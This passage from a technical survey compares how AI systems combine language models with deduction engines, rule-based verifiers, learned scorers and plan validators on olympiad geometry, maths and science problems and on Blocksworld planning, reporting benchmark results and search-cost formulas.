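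Few human geometry proofs exist in a form that programs can read, so Trinh and colleagues used the deduction engine to produce training data. They generated random diagrams, used the engine to derive every fact it could about each one, and traced each fact back to the premises it needed. Some proofs used points that the theorem's statement did not need. The model learned to supply these points, called auxiliary constructions. The process produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which included auxiliary constructions. The model was small, with 151 million parameters.

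### How much the engine solves by itself

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 IMO problems from 2000 onwards. They also ran the deduction engine alone and with constructions from sources other than the language model.

| System | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Geometric rules alone | 7 |
| Full engine (rules and algebra) | 14 |
| Engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
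| Engine with constructions from hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry (engine with trained model) | 25 |

The engine alone accounts for 14 of the 25 solutions. When GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, suggested constructions, the engine solved only one more problem, so general knowledge of geometry was not enough. AlphaGeometry's model was also trained on millions of the engine's own deductions. When the researchers trained it only on proofs with constructions, the system solved 21 problems instead of 25. They concluded that a model chooses better points if it has learned what the engine can derive without help.

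AlphaGeometry used most of its search budget on a few hard problems. It still solved 21 problems when the beam width was 8 instead of 512, and the same number with the full width but a search depth of only 2.

In a larger test, the engine accounted for an even larger share of the problems AlphaGeometry solved. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*, ran AlphaGeometry on 225 olympiad problems. The engine alone solved 74, and the full system solved 102. The redesigned engine in their own system, TongGeometry, solved 101 without a language model, one fewer than the full AlphaGeometry system. With its language models, TongGeometry solved 183. On the 30 IMO problems, its engine solved 18 and the full system solved all 30, in at most 38 minutes each on a machine with one consumer graphics card. The 225 problems may favour TongGeometry,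 because they came from the collection its developers had used to guide how they generated training data.

TongGeometry also partly compensates for the engine's inability to grade failed attempts by using a learned scorer that estimates how many steps remain before a proof. Adding the scorer raised the number of solved problems from 28 to 30 on the IMO set and from 177 to 183 on the larger one.

*Euclid-Omni* (Li, Bi and colleagues, 2026) again shows a gap between general and specially trained models. Its engine alone solved 16 of the 30 problems. It solved 17 with constructions from either GPT-4o or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 22 with those from a 7-billion-parameter model the team trained on 100,000 generated problems. Both general models were well behind the best of 2026, so the experiment does not show how much a current general model would add.

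### AlphaGeometry2: more samples and a faster engine

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to all 45 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, split into 50 problems. Of these, the original AlphaGeometry solved 27 and AlphaGeometry2 solved 42. The new deduction engine alone solved 16.

The remaining 26 solutions needed constructions and took many attempts to find. With greedy decoding and no search tree, the models found only 2 of the 26. With 32 samples at a temperature of 1, still without a tree, they found 9. Lower temperatures produced too many repeated suggestions, and higher ones produced more syntax errors.

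Sampling more constructions here increases the number of problems solved. The engine detects a successful construction whenever the goal enters the deductive closure, so coverage equals the share of problems solved.

But expanding a single search tree beyond a beam width of 128, a depth of 4 and 32 samples per attempt solved no additional problems. AlphaGeometry2 therefore runs several kinds of search in parallel, with different models. Some trees are wide and shallow, others narrow and deep, and some let the model propose several points at once.

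AlphaGeometry2's search trees share proven facts through a common database. Suppose an attempt adds a point and fails to reach the goal, but the engine proves along the way that two of the original lines are parallel. The lines are parallel with or without the extra point, so every other attempt can use the fact. AlphaGeometry2 also gives the language model more information than its predecessor did: what the engine has derived, what would follow if the goal were true, and what appears to hold when a program measures the diagram.

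The engine became over 300 times faster. On 25 IMO problems that it could not solve without constructions, the old version took about 1,180 seconds on average and the new one about 3.4. Part of the gain came from rewriting the core computation in C++, and part from better algorithms. To find similar triangles, the old engine compared combinations of points, and in the worst case the work grew with the eighth power of the number of points. The new engine goes through every set of three points once, so its work grows with the cube of that number. It records each triangle's shape in a lookup table, and triangles with the same entry are similar.

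The deduction engine's speed matters because the engine must run again after every construction. A tree with width 128, depth 4 and 32 samples needs up to 128 × 4 × 32 = 16,384 runs. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, measured the original engine at about 43 seconds per problem. At that rate, 16,384 runs in sequence would take about eight days, while an engine 300 times faster would need about 40 minutes. The original AlphaGeometry could search widely only because it ran on thousands of processors in parallel. A faster engine also produces training data more quickly.

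The new engine is faster, and it can also handle two points with different names and the same position, which the original could not. Suppose the task is to prove that the intersection X of two lines lies on a certain circle. It may be easier to define a new point X′ where the first line meets the circle, and then prove that X′ lies on the second line. X and X′ then lie on both lines, so they are the same point, and X lies on the circle.

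### Random points in place of the model

All these systems solved more problems with a trained model than without one. That result doesn't show whether the model chose its points well, because any extra points might have helped. Duan and colleagues tested this by removing the model.

Their simplest system runs the engine and, if it fails, adds randomly chosen constructions and tries again. It solved 25 of the 30 IMO problems, matching AlphaGeometry's reported result. The engine without added points solved 15.

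Their main system, HAGeo, uses a heuristic instead of choosing points purely at random. It calculates the positions of possible new points and looks for coincidences. For instance, a segment's midpoint becomes a candidate if it also lies on another line or circle in the diagram, as does a point where three or more lines meet. HAGeo picks one candidate at random in each of six rounds, then runs the deduction engine. With up to 4,096 such attempts per problem, it solved 28 of the 30 problems without a graphics card.

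Duan and colleagues also assembled 409 olympiad problems that people had rated for difficulty from 1 to 7. The table shows how many each system solved. The random and heuristic systems had 2,048 attempts per problem.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
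| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

Random points probably work so well because useless ones do little harm. An attempt can add several points at once, and only one combination among thousands has to lead to a proof.

The random system and AlphaGeometry differed in more than how they chose points, so their results do not show that AlphaGeometry's model was no better than chance. The random system used HAGeo's engine, which is about 24 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and can handle two names for the same point. Duan and colleagues also cut AlphaGeometry's beam width from the original experiment's 512 to 16 to fit it onto one machine. Trinh and colleagues had compared a model with a heuristic more fairly, using the same engine and similar computing power for both. The system solved 25 problems with the model and 18 with the heuristic. But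 the heuristic consisted of fixed templates, which Duan and colleagues consider weak, and Trinh and colleagues did not try random points.

A clean test of the model would compare it with the heuristic and random points, using the same engine and number of runs for each. AlphaGeometry's rise from 14 to 25 problems solved is weak evidence of learned skill, since random points took a comparable engine from 15 to 25.

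The choice of points still matters. HAGeo and the random system used the same engine and had equal budgets, but HAGeo solved 59 more of the 409 problems. Even with four times as many attempts, the random system solved 218, compared with HAGeo's 263. AlphaGeometry2 and TongGeometry solved all 30 IMO problems and HAGeo solved 28, but a two-problem gap on so small a set is weak evidence of which method chooses points better.

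### InternGeometry: a larger model that uses the engine's replies

InternGeometry gives the language model much more to do. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) built it around a 32-billion-parameter model, about ten times the size they give for AlphaGeometry2's (*Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*). The model reasons in ordinary language, then either adds a construction or proposes an intermediate claim for the engine to prove. It uses the result to choose its next step, for up to 200 steps per attempt.

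With 256 attempts per problem, InternGeometry solved 44 of the 50 IMO problems. When it could add constructions but not propose claims, it solved 35. An intermediate claim gives the model information about the diagram even when the system cannot yet prove the main goal. Without a summary of earlier steps, the system solved only 20.

Models also tend to repeat themselves in long attempts, so InternGeometry applies a simple rule-based check to each output. The system rejects an output and samples again if it repeats an earlier action, contains no valid action or uses the same type of action too many times in a row. The check uses no knowledge of geometry, but it keeps the generator from wasting its limited number of steps. Without it, InternGeometry solved 38 problems.

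Each attempt makes few engine calls compared with a search tree, but the total is large. Zhao and colleagues calculate a maximum of 256 × 200 = 51,200 steps per problem, about three times as many as AlphaGeometry2's best single tree needs, though fewer than they estimate for its full collection of trees and models. Each call also takes less computation, because the engine has to add one object or test one claim instead of attempting the whole problem. The computation shifts to the language model, which generated an average of 89,600 tokens per attempt, or about 23 million for 256 attempts.

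With the same total number of steps, a few long attempts solved more problems than many short ones. A long attempt can build on what the engine has already proved or failed to prove, whereas each new attempt starts from scratch.

InternGeometry needed about 13,000 training examples, compared with about 300 million for AlphaGeometry2, but the two figures are not directly comparable because InternGeometry started from a model that had already learned to reason about mathematics. Its developers also added theorems to the deduction engine, which may account for some of the improvement over AlphaGeometry2.

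### Problems outside the formal language

A deduction engine can work only on problems its formal language can express. The original AlphaGeometry's language covered 66% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. AlphaGeometry2 raised this to 88% by adding, among other things, moving points and linear equations between lengths or angles. The remaining problems involve three-dimensional figures, inequalities, non-linear equations or an unspecified number of points. One problem from 2001, for example, is to prove that the sum of two angles is less than 90°.

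Scores on the 30-problem set overstate performance on olympiad geometry as a whole, because Trinh and colleagues included only problems that AlphaGeometry's language could state. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of those 30 problems (83%), but 54% of the full set of 50.

AlphaGeometry2 failed on eight of the 50 problems, including six that its language could not express. InternGeometry failed only on those six, so it solved every problem that AlphaGeometry2's language could express. A larger search cannot help AlphaGeometry2 solve the six. The SQL grammar that could not express `IS NOT NULL` had a similar gap, but the gap in AlphaGeometry2 is easier to notice because nobody can enter the problems it excludes.

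AlphaGeometry2's language could express the other two problems, from 2018 and 2023, but its search did not solve them. Chervonyi and colleagues attribute this to missing theorems. Human solvers would use techniques such as inversion, which turns circles into lines and lines into circles, but the engine has no rules for inversion. A proof from simpler rules may exist, but it would be longer and need more constructions. InternGeometry solved both problems using its larger set of theorems. Its proof for the 2018 problem used elementary methods, while most people had used inversion, trigonometry or complex numbers.

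AlphaGeometry2 also fails on some harder problems that the language does cover. Chervonyi and colleagues collected 30 of the hardest problems that experts had proposed for the IMO but the organisers had not used, and the system solved 20 of them.

Extending the approach to other subjects requires building another deduction engine. The survey *AI for Mathematics* by Ju and Dong (2026) observes that these systems are highly specialized and may not transfer to other fields without substantial changes. A proof assistant such as Lean covers far more of mathematics, but it mainly checks proofs it is given.

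### Translation errors and a faulty proof

Someone also has to translate each problem into the formal language. In AlphaGeometry's language, the premises of the isosceles triangle theorem are `triangle a b c; a b = a c`. The goal, that the angles at B and C are equal, is written `eqangle b a b c c b c a`. Chervonyi and colleagues tried to automate this step with Gemini, Google's general language model. They gave it worked examples, asked for five translations of each problem, then had it combine them into one. This worked for 33 of the 44 problems that the language can express.

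Duan and colleagues had less success using GPT-4o to translate a broader collection of contest problems. Fewer than 20% of the translations passed a numerical check without manual correction. The check tests whether the conclusion holds in a drawn diagram, so it can detect a false translation but not a true statement that differs from the original problem.

The formal version of a problem can be weaker than the original, as happened with a problem from the 2004 IMO. The original requires a proof that a certain point lies on side BC of a triangle. The formal version that Trinh and colleagues used requires only that the point be on the line through B and C, which continues beyond the triangle. AlphaGeometry proved this weaker statement correctly. It also found that one of the problem's conditions was unnecessary, which made its theorem more general than the translated one. But the proof does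 not guarantee that the point lies between B and C, as the contest required.

Language models that write proofs in ordinary language need no translation, and they have improved quickly. Chervonyi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1 model solved none of the 50 problems. In 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points on the whole IMO, which also covers algebra, number theory and combinatorics. A model from the Chinese company RedNote achieved a perfect score in July 2026, as Chen reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). A specialised engine is therefore no longer the only way to solve such problems. Its remaining advantage is that it derives every step by explicit rules, whereas a proof in ordinary language still needs a reader or another checker.

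That advantage depends on a correct implementation. Duan and colleagues found an error in AlphaGeometry's published proof of a 2020 IMO problem. One step assumes that three points lie on a line, which the proof never establishes. The engine accepted this step even though its rules should have excluded it. Duan and colleagues suspect a software error and credit AlphaGeometry with 24 solutions instead of 25. For HAGeo, they had an IMO gold medallist manually check the proofs of the 30-problem set.

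## Quantitative science problems: checking arithmetic and units before a learned scorer

A deduction engine can finish a geometry proof by itself once the right points are in the diagram. This rarely works for physics and chemistry problems, because they are written in ordinary text that does not specify which laws apply. A program can still repeat each calculation in a language model's solution and check its units, but it cannot determine whether that calculation is needed to solve the problem.

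NS-PRM, introduced in *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (August 2026), therefore grades each step in two stages. A rule-based verifier checks types, arithmetic and units. A learned scorer then judges whether the step applies the right principle to the right quantities. The generator is Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the scorer started from a model of the same size and family.

### One round of the search

A program cannot reliably check arithmetic in free prose, so the generator writes each step as a structured record that names an operation, the quantities it uses, and the result with its unit. The operations come from a fixed list of 128 calculations, such as `calc_kinetic_energy` and `solve_quadratic`, and 15 logical moves, such as substituting one equation into another. Before the search starts, a small language model lists the quantities given in the problem.

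Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s accelerates at 2 m/s² for 5 seconds and reaches 20 m/s, and the problem is to find how far it travels in that time. The distance is the initial velocity times the time, plus half the acceleration times the time squared, which gives 10 × 5 + ½ × 2 × 5² = 75 metres.

With a beam width of 8, each round of the search goes as follows:

1. The generator proposes four next steps for each of the eight partial solutions, which makes 32 candidates.
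2. The verifier repeats each calculation and discards the candidates that fail a check.
3. The learned scorer gives each remaining step a probability of being right in its context.
4. The search adds the logarithm of that probability to the partial solution's running total and keeps the eight highest totals.

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so one badly rated step can sink an otherwise good solution.

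The type check confirms that the step refers to quantities of the right kind. The arithmetic check compares the stated result with the recomputed one and allows a difference of one part in 100,000. That is strict: a step that rounds 10/3 to 3.33 is off by one part in 1,000 and fails. For units, the verifier uses a software library called Pint, which treats joules and kg·m²/s² as the same thing. Four candidate steps for the car problem show the result:

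| Initial velocity used | Stated result | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 75 m | accepts |
| 10 m/s | 85 m | rejects (arithmetic) |
| 10 m/s | 75 m/s | rejects (unit) |
| 20 m/s | 125 m | accepts |

The last step is wrong, because it uses the final velocity where the initial one belongs. Catching it is the scorer's job.

Some steps, such as an insight about a diagram, do not fit the fixed list. The verifier then abstains, and the scorer has to judge the whole step, including any arithmetic. The verifier abstained on 4.2% of operations in algebra and calculus problems from the MATH benchmark, but on 38.5% in geometry problems. Abstaining avoids false rejections like those of the SQL grammar in the Spider experiment, but the guarantee no longer covers those steps. NS-PRM outperformed a standard process reward model by 4.5 percentage points on the algebra and calculus problems and by 3.2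 on the geometry problems.

### What checking first saves

The order of the two checks matters for cost because the scorer is a large neural network and the verifier is a small program. Suppose a round produces n candidates and scoring one of them costs C. Scoring them all costs nC. If the verifier first rejects a share r, only (1 − r)n candidates reach the scorer, and the scoring cost falls to

(1 − r) × nC.

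Each check also takes a small amount of computation, c, so the total is n × (c + (1 − r)C). Checking first therefore saves computation whenever r is greater than c/C. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* puts c at about 0.05 billion operations and C at about 14.5 billion, so the verifier saves computation if it rejects more than about one step in 300.

The formula leaves out the generator, which still has to write the steps that the verifier rejects. Total time therefore falls proportionally less than scorer calls do. On MATH at width 8, the verifier rejected 28% of the steps, which cut scorer calls to 0.72 of the baseline and total time to 0.78.

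A developer can also use the saving to widen the beam. With r = 0.28, the same number of scorer calls supports a beam about 1.39 times as wide (1/0.72). The table gives scorer calls and time relative to the baseline at width 8.

| Search | Beam width | Scorer calls | Time | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer only | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 81.0% |
| Verifier first | 8 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 82.6% |
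| Verifier first | 11 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 83.8% |
| Scorer only | 16 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 82.3% |
| Verifier first | 16 | 1.44 | 1.50 | 84.2% |
| Verifier first | 22 | 1.98 | 2.05 | 85.6% |

The paper's text gives larger figures than its table. The text says that the saving allows widths of 14 and 28, and that the gain at equal computation is 4.5 points. The table lists widths of 11 and 22, and a gain of 3.3 points (85.6% against 82.3%). The formula for computation supports the table, since a width of 28 would require the verifier to reject 43% of steps instead of 28%.

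### How much accuracy the verifier adds

Doubling the search width without a verifier raised accuracy by 1.3 points and doubled the number of scorer calls. Adding the verifier at width 8 raised accuracy by 1.6 points and reduced the number of calls. But the verifier may not explain all of this improvement, because NS-PRM's scorer had special training, while the baseline used a conventional process reward model.

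Another experiment held the scorer constant. The generator wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the system picked one. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the scorer alone picked a right answer for 47.8% of problems on average, and the scorer with the verifier did so for 51.5%. Majority voting reached 48.1%, slightly more than the scorer alone. Coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the eight solutions was right, was 61.4%, so the full system missed an available right answer on about 10% of problems.

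The full system's lead over majority voting is also uneven. About three quarters of it comes from AMC, a benchmark of American school contest problems, where the full system scored 73.5% and majority voting scored 57.5%. On two of the other five benchmarks, voting did as well or slightly better.

The 3.7-point gain from the verifier probably overstates the gain from adding a verifier to an ordinary scorer. NS-PRM's scorer was trained only on steps that had passed the verifier, so without the verifier it has to score arithmetic mistakes that its training did not cover.

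Most of these measurements come from pure mathematics, where units rarely appear. For physics and chemistry, the researchers trained the scorer further on 2,000 example solutions. The verifier then added 3.6 points on average across a set of science benchmarks, about the same as in mathematics.

### Steps that pass every check and are still wrong

In the car problem, the wrong step gives 20 × 5 + ½ × 2 × 5² = 125 metres. The arithmetic and the unit are correct. Both velocities are in metres per second, so no check of types or units can distinguish them. The error is in how the formula was applied to the situation in the problem, which the verifier does not check.

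In another example from *Neuro-symbolic PRM*, a problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 3 m/s, which is 9 joules. A step that computes the momentum instead, 6 kg·m/s, also passes every check. This mistake is easier to catch later, because momentum has the wrong unit for an energy. The 125 metres in the car problem have the right unit for a distance, so even a unit check on the final answer would accept them.

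Mistakes can also enter before the search begins. The small model that lists the given quantities listed them all correctly in 95.2% of validation problems. In the other 4.8%, the search starts from a faulty list, and a calculation that uses a misread number but is otherwise correct passes every check.

The researchers trained the scorer on this kind of error. They took correct steps and had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, suggest a plausible wrong formula or a wrong variable with the same unit. A program then recalculated the result so that the altered step would pass the verifier. This produced 140,000 pairs of right and wrong steps. Training penalised the scorer unless it rated the right step in each pair at least 0.5 higher than the wrong one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

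Both kinds of alteration helped. On ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the faulty step in a solution, scorers trained only on wrong formulas or only on wrong variables reached about 71 out of 100, while a scorer trained on a mixture of the two reached 75.4.

A common alternative is to let the model write its calculations as a Python program. Python catches crashes and never makes arithmetic mistakes, but it will run a wrong formula without raising an error. The researchers compared the two approaches on 200 MATH problems with the same generator and computing budget. On 100 problems that took at most four steps, the Python system got 82% right and NS-PRM got 88%. On 100 longer problems, the Python system got 67% right and NS-PRM got 78%. The Python system returned a wrong answer with no error message on 21% of the longer problems, compared with 5% for NS-PRM.

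If both rates are shares of all 100 long problems, NS-PRM had more visible failures than Python, 17 compared with 12. But it had fewer wrong answers overall, and it turned some silent failures into visible ones, which the user can at least notice. The researchers credit the checks on units and structure. However, MATH problems rarely have units, and a swapped variable passes both checks, so the learned scorer probably caught many of these errors.

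A step can also be correct but useless. Fadeeva and colleagues describe models that restate the problem or list its constraints without starting on a solution. Such steps contain no errors for a verifier to reject, and a scorer that grades only correctness tends to rate them highly. A search can fill its beam with them and never reach an answer.

### Why the highest score is often too high

After the verifier has finished, the search depends on the learned scorer, and searching amplifies the effect of the scorer's mistakes. Suppose that an accurate score would be 0.7 for a right step and 0.5 for a wrong one, and that the scorer is typically off by 0.2 in either direction. A single wrong step will usually score lower than the right one, but the highest-scoring of 31 wrong steps will probably score about 0.9. A search that keeps the highest scores therefore favours the steps that the scorer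 has most overrated, a problem researchers call over-optimisation.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derived a limit on how many candidates a scorer can handle. Let Δ be the difference in true quality between right and wrong steps, and σ the standard deviation of the scorer's errors. Suppose that one of n candidates is right. The highest score among the n − 1 wrong ones then exceeds their true quality by roughly

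σ√(2 ln(n − 1)),

which is slightly too high for small n. The right step's own score has no such bonus, because it is a single draw. On average, the right step stays ahead as long as Δ is larger than the bonus, which means as long as

n < 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

The limit is between two and three candidates if Δ equals σ, about 8 if Δ is twice σ, and about 91 if Δ is three times σ. A somewhat better scorer can therefore support a much larger search.

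The formula also implies that a verifier does little to reduce the bonus from lucky scores in general. Rejecting 28% of 32 candidates leaves 23, which lowers the bonus by only about 5%. A verifier helps more if the scorer tends to overrate invalid steps more than valid ones.

Even past the limit, random errors of equal size make a search less effective but no worse than drawing a single sample. With 16 candidates, one right step and Δ equal to σ, which is well past the limit, the right step still has the highest score about one time in four, compared with one in 16 for a random pick. A search does worse than a single sample only if something else goes wrong, such as the scorer consistently preferring certain wrong steps.

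Experiments by Dalal and colleagues suggest that this happens. They ran beam search on 5,975 questions from ten subjects with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the score was the generator's own confidence in its text, widening the beam from 1 to 4 cut accuracy from 59.7% to 54.3% for Meta's Llama and from 42.4% to 38.5% for Mistral, and made no difference for Qwen. Presumably the generator was confident in fluent mistakes. When a process reward model provided the score instead, the same widening raised accuracy for all three models, by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

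Near-tied scores are a warning sign that can be detected without an answer key. In one subject, the two best candidates had nearly the same score in 44% of confidence-based selections, so the choice between them was close to arbitrary. A developer can look for such near-ties in a small trial, or compare widths 1 and 2 on problems with known answers. The experiments stopped at width 4 because of their cost, so they do not show when the process reward model would stop helping.

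In February 2025, Yu and colleagues compared beam search guided by learned scorers with repeated sampling on MATH, at 32 solutions per problem. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution. With a process reward model, beam search trailed repeated sampling by 11.6 points on the easiest level and 43.8 on the second hardest. With another learned scorer, which estimates the chance of reaching a right answer, it trailed by 23.9 points on the hardest level, and by 32.8 when the training problems did not include that level. The older 7-billion-parameter models in the study may exaggerate these gaps. Coverage also favours repeated sampling, because independent solutions differ more from one another than those in a beam.

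When the system has to return a single answer, the difference is smaller. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and its matching process reward model on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Sampling eight full solutions and picking the one with the best final score gave 72.7% accuracy on average, compared with 71.9% for the best beam search. The difference was not statistically significant, even though the searches generated considerably more text.

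Cinquin and colleagues traced the problem to scores for unfinished solutions. The correlation between the score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Picking among finished solutions uses only the more reliable late scores, while beam search has to use the early ones to decide which partial solutions to discard.

Errors also accumulate over a long solution. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) proves a bound on this effect for beam search that keeps one partial solution, and extends it to wider beams. To succeed, the search must keep a workable partial solution at every step, so the probabilities of keeping one at each step multiply. If a search has a 2% chance of deleting its last workable partial solution at each step, it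 has a 67% chance of still having one after 20 steps.

Experiments from August 2026 compared beam search guided by a process reward model with picking the best of the same number of finished solutions. Across two generators, four benchmarks and two budgets, beam search did worse in nine comparisons, better in five and equally well in two.

NS-PRM showed no such decline, and its accuracy on MATH was still rising at a width of 22. However, the test was favourable because the scorer's training problems came from the same benchmark. In a November 2026 study, Fadeeva and colleagues tested a scorer both inside and outside its training subject, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen generator. Beam search guided by step correctness scored 77.4% on MATH, compared with 70.6% for a single sample. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, beam search scored 44.8% and a single sample scored 56.0%.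 Beam search also got worse as the budget grew on science questions and on olympiad problems outside the scorer's training data.

### Searches that rely less on the score

One remedy is to keep partial solutions that differ from one another. If a scorer overrates one line of attack, it will probably overrate every version of it, and ordinary beam search may fill the whole beam with near-copies. Joo and Klabjan's method, maximin search, subtracts a penalty for similarity. It picks the set of partial solutions that maximises

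total score − B√S,

where B reflects how far the scores may be wrong, and S adds up the similarities between all pairs in the set, counting each pair in both orders and each solution with itself. For two identical solutions S is 4, and for two unrelated ones it is 2. Suppose B is 0.2, and the choice is between near-copies scoring 0.80 and 0.79 and unrelated solutions scoring 0.80 and 0.70. The near-copies get 1.59 − 0.40 = 1.19, and the unrelated pair gets 1.50 − 0.28 = 1.22. The search keeps the unrelated pair, although its scores are lower.

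With Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 model and a budget of 64, the method raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 66.4% to 70.2%. It added less than 1% to the running time and needed no new training. Joo and Klabjan added random noise to the scores on a sample of 100 problems. At one noise level, ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy, while maximin search lost 1.4%.

Fadeeva and colleagues introduce chance instead. They call their method verifier-guided self-consistency, although its "verifier" is a learned scorer. The generator proposes one step at a time. One learned scorer estimates V, the probability that the step is correct, and another estimates Q, the probability that a continuation from there will reach the right answer. The system accepts the step with probability

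(V × Q)^α,

where α sets how much to trust the scorers. With α = 1, the system accepts a step with V × Q = 0.9 nine times in ten. With α = 10, it accepts that step about a third of the time, and a step with V × Q = 0.7 only about 3% of the time. After a rejection, the generator proposes another step. If the system rejects five in a row, it picks one of them at random, with better odds for higher scores. It builds five complete solutions this way and returns the most common answer.

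The table gives accuracy in per cent. The average covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and logic.

| Method | MATH | ScienceQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 70.6 | 56.0 | 47.9 |
| Majority vote of 25 samples | 76.5 | 63.4 | 56.2 |
| Beam search guided by V | 77.4 | 44.8 | 46.0 |
| Beam search guided by Q | 80.1 | 64.8 | 58.7 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency (α = 10) | 81.1 | 70.3 | 63.1 |

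Random acceptance accounts for only a small part of the lead over the weakest beam search. What the scorer measures and how the system picks its final answer both mattered more. Guiding beam search by Q instead of V raised the average by 12.7 points, because Q is low for correct steps that don't help reach the answer. Guiding it by V × Q and taking a vote among the finished solutions brought the average to 60.8%, within 2.3 points of the full method.

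The method used about 290 trillion operations per MATH problem, compared with 45 trillion for the majority vote, even though both generated about the same amount of text. Most of the difference comes from running the scorers, which are several times larger than the generator. Rejecting invalid steps before scoring would therefore reduce computation by a larger proportion in a system like this than in NS-PRM, where the generator and the scorer are the same size.

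### Learned scorers where nobody has written the rules

For many tasks, no one has written a verifier for checking new answers. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a general language model to score answers to such tasks, without extra training. Despite its name, the system is also a learned scorer.

The scorer reads two finished attempts at a task and rates each from 1 to 20. Kwok and colleagues average all 20 possible ratings, weighted by the model's probability for each. If the model gives 15 a probability of 0.6 and 16 a probability of 0.4, the score is 15.4. A simple judge would return only the most probable rating. On pairs of attempts at Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, a simple judge gave equal ratings 27% of the time, while the averaged scores never tied. The system also repeats each rating eight times, uses three separate criteria and runs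 a small tournament among the attempts.

In the July 2026 experiments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did the scoring. The table gives the share of tasks solved, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Attempts per task | Average attempt | Chosen attempt | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 | 83.1 | 86.5 | 92.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 76.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 |

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software issues with hidden tests. On MedAgentBench, which uses simulated patient records, choosing among five attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 raised the success rate from 70.2% to 73.3%. On videos of robots, the same approach picked the recording with more progress 87.4% of the time, compared with 81.4% for a scorer trained specifically on robot data.

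These are real gains on tasks done by strong models, and they took far less work than writing rules for each subject. Still, the scorer recovered only 38% of the possible improvement on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench. The SWE-bench attempts came from three models. The best of these solved 76.8% alone, and using the scorer improved on that by 1.4 points.

The conditions also limited over-optimisation. The scorer chose among three to five finished attempts, so there were few chances for a lucky score, and it never scored an unfinished one. Repeating the rating helped average out random errors. On pairs of attempts from Terminal-Bench, the scorer picked the right one 74.7% of the time with one rating and 77.5% with 16. But repetition cannot remove a consistent bias towards a certain kind of mistake, and Kwok and colleagues found that the gains faded on harder examples for this reason.

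One of their examples asks for a faster version of a slow database query that returns the same results. The successful attempt ran both queries on the original database and compared the outputs, but the failed attempt never made that comparison. Over 100 trials, the learned scorer preferred the successful attempt 77 times. A short program that made the same comparison would have detected any difference in the results on that database every time.

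## Planning problems: asking again until a plan validator accepts

A planning problem describes a starting situation, a set of actions and a goal. The answer is a plan, a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. A short program can check a finished plan completely, so researchers have used these problems to compare rule-based verifiers with language models that check their own work.

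### How a validator replays a plan

Blocksworld, the most common test, has lettered blocks on a table and a hand that holds one block at a time. The hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down on the table, stack it on another block or unstack it. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. For example, the hand can lift a block only if the hand is empty and the block is clear, with nothing on top of it. Researchers write these rules, called the domain model, in a formal language named PDDL.

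Suppose block C is on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A validator replays a proposed plan from the starting situation, one action at a time:

| Step | Action | Preconditions | Situation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | hold | hand holds C, A is clear |
| 2 | Put C down | hold | C is on the table |
| 3 | Pick up A | hold | hand holds A |
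| 4 | Stack A on B | hold | A is on B |
| 5 | Pick up B | fail: B is not clear | |
| 6 | Stack B on C | not reached | |

The validator rejects the plan at step 5 because A is now on top of B. No later action can fix this, so a program could also stop the generator at that point. *interwhen*, for example, runs checks while the model is still reasoning. If the plan had ended after step 4, every action would have been possible, but the validator would still have rejected it because B was not on C. A valid plan moves B onto C before it moves A.

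The standard validator, VAL, accepts any plan that works, even one that looks nothing like a reference solution. It is both sound and complete for problems like this one, as long as the domain model is right. If a warehouse model leaves out a crane's weight limit, VAL will accept plans that overload the crane.

### LLM-Modulo

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed a general design built around validators. In their tests, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans were executable and reached the goal, and they concluded that a language model is best treated as a broad but unreliable source of ideas. In an LLM-Modulo system, the model generates a candidate plan and a set of external critics accepts or rejects it.

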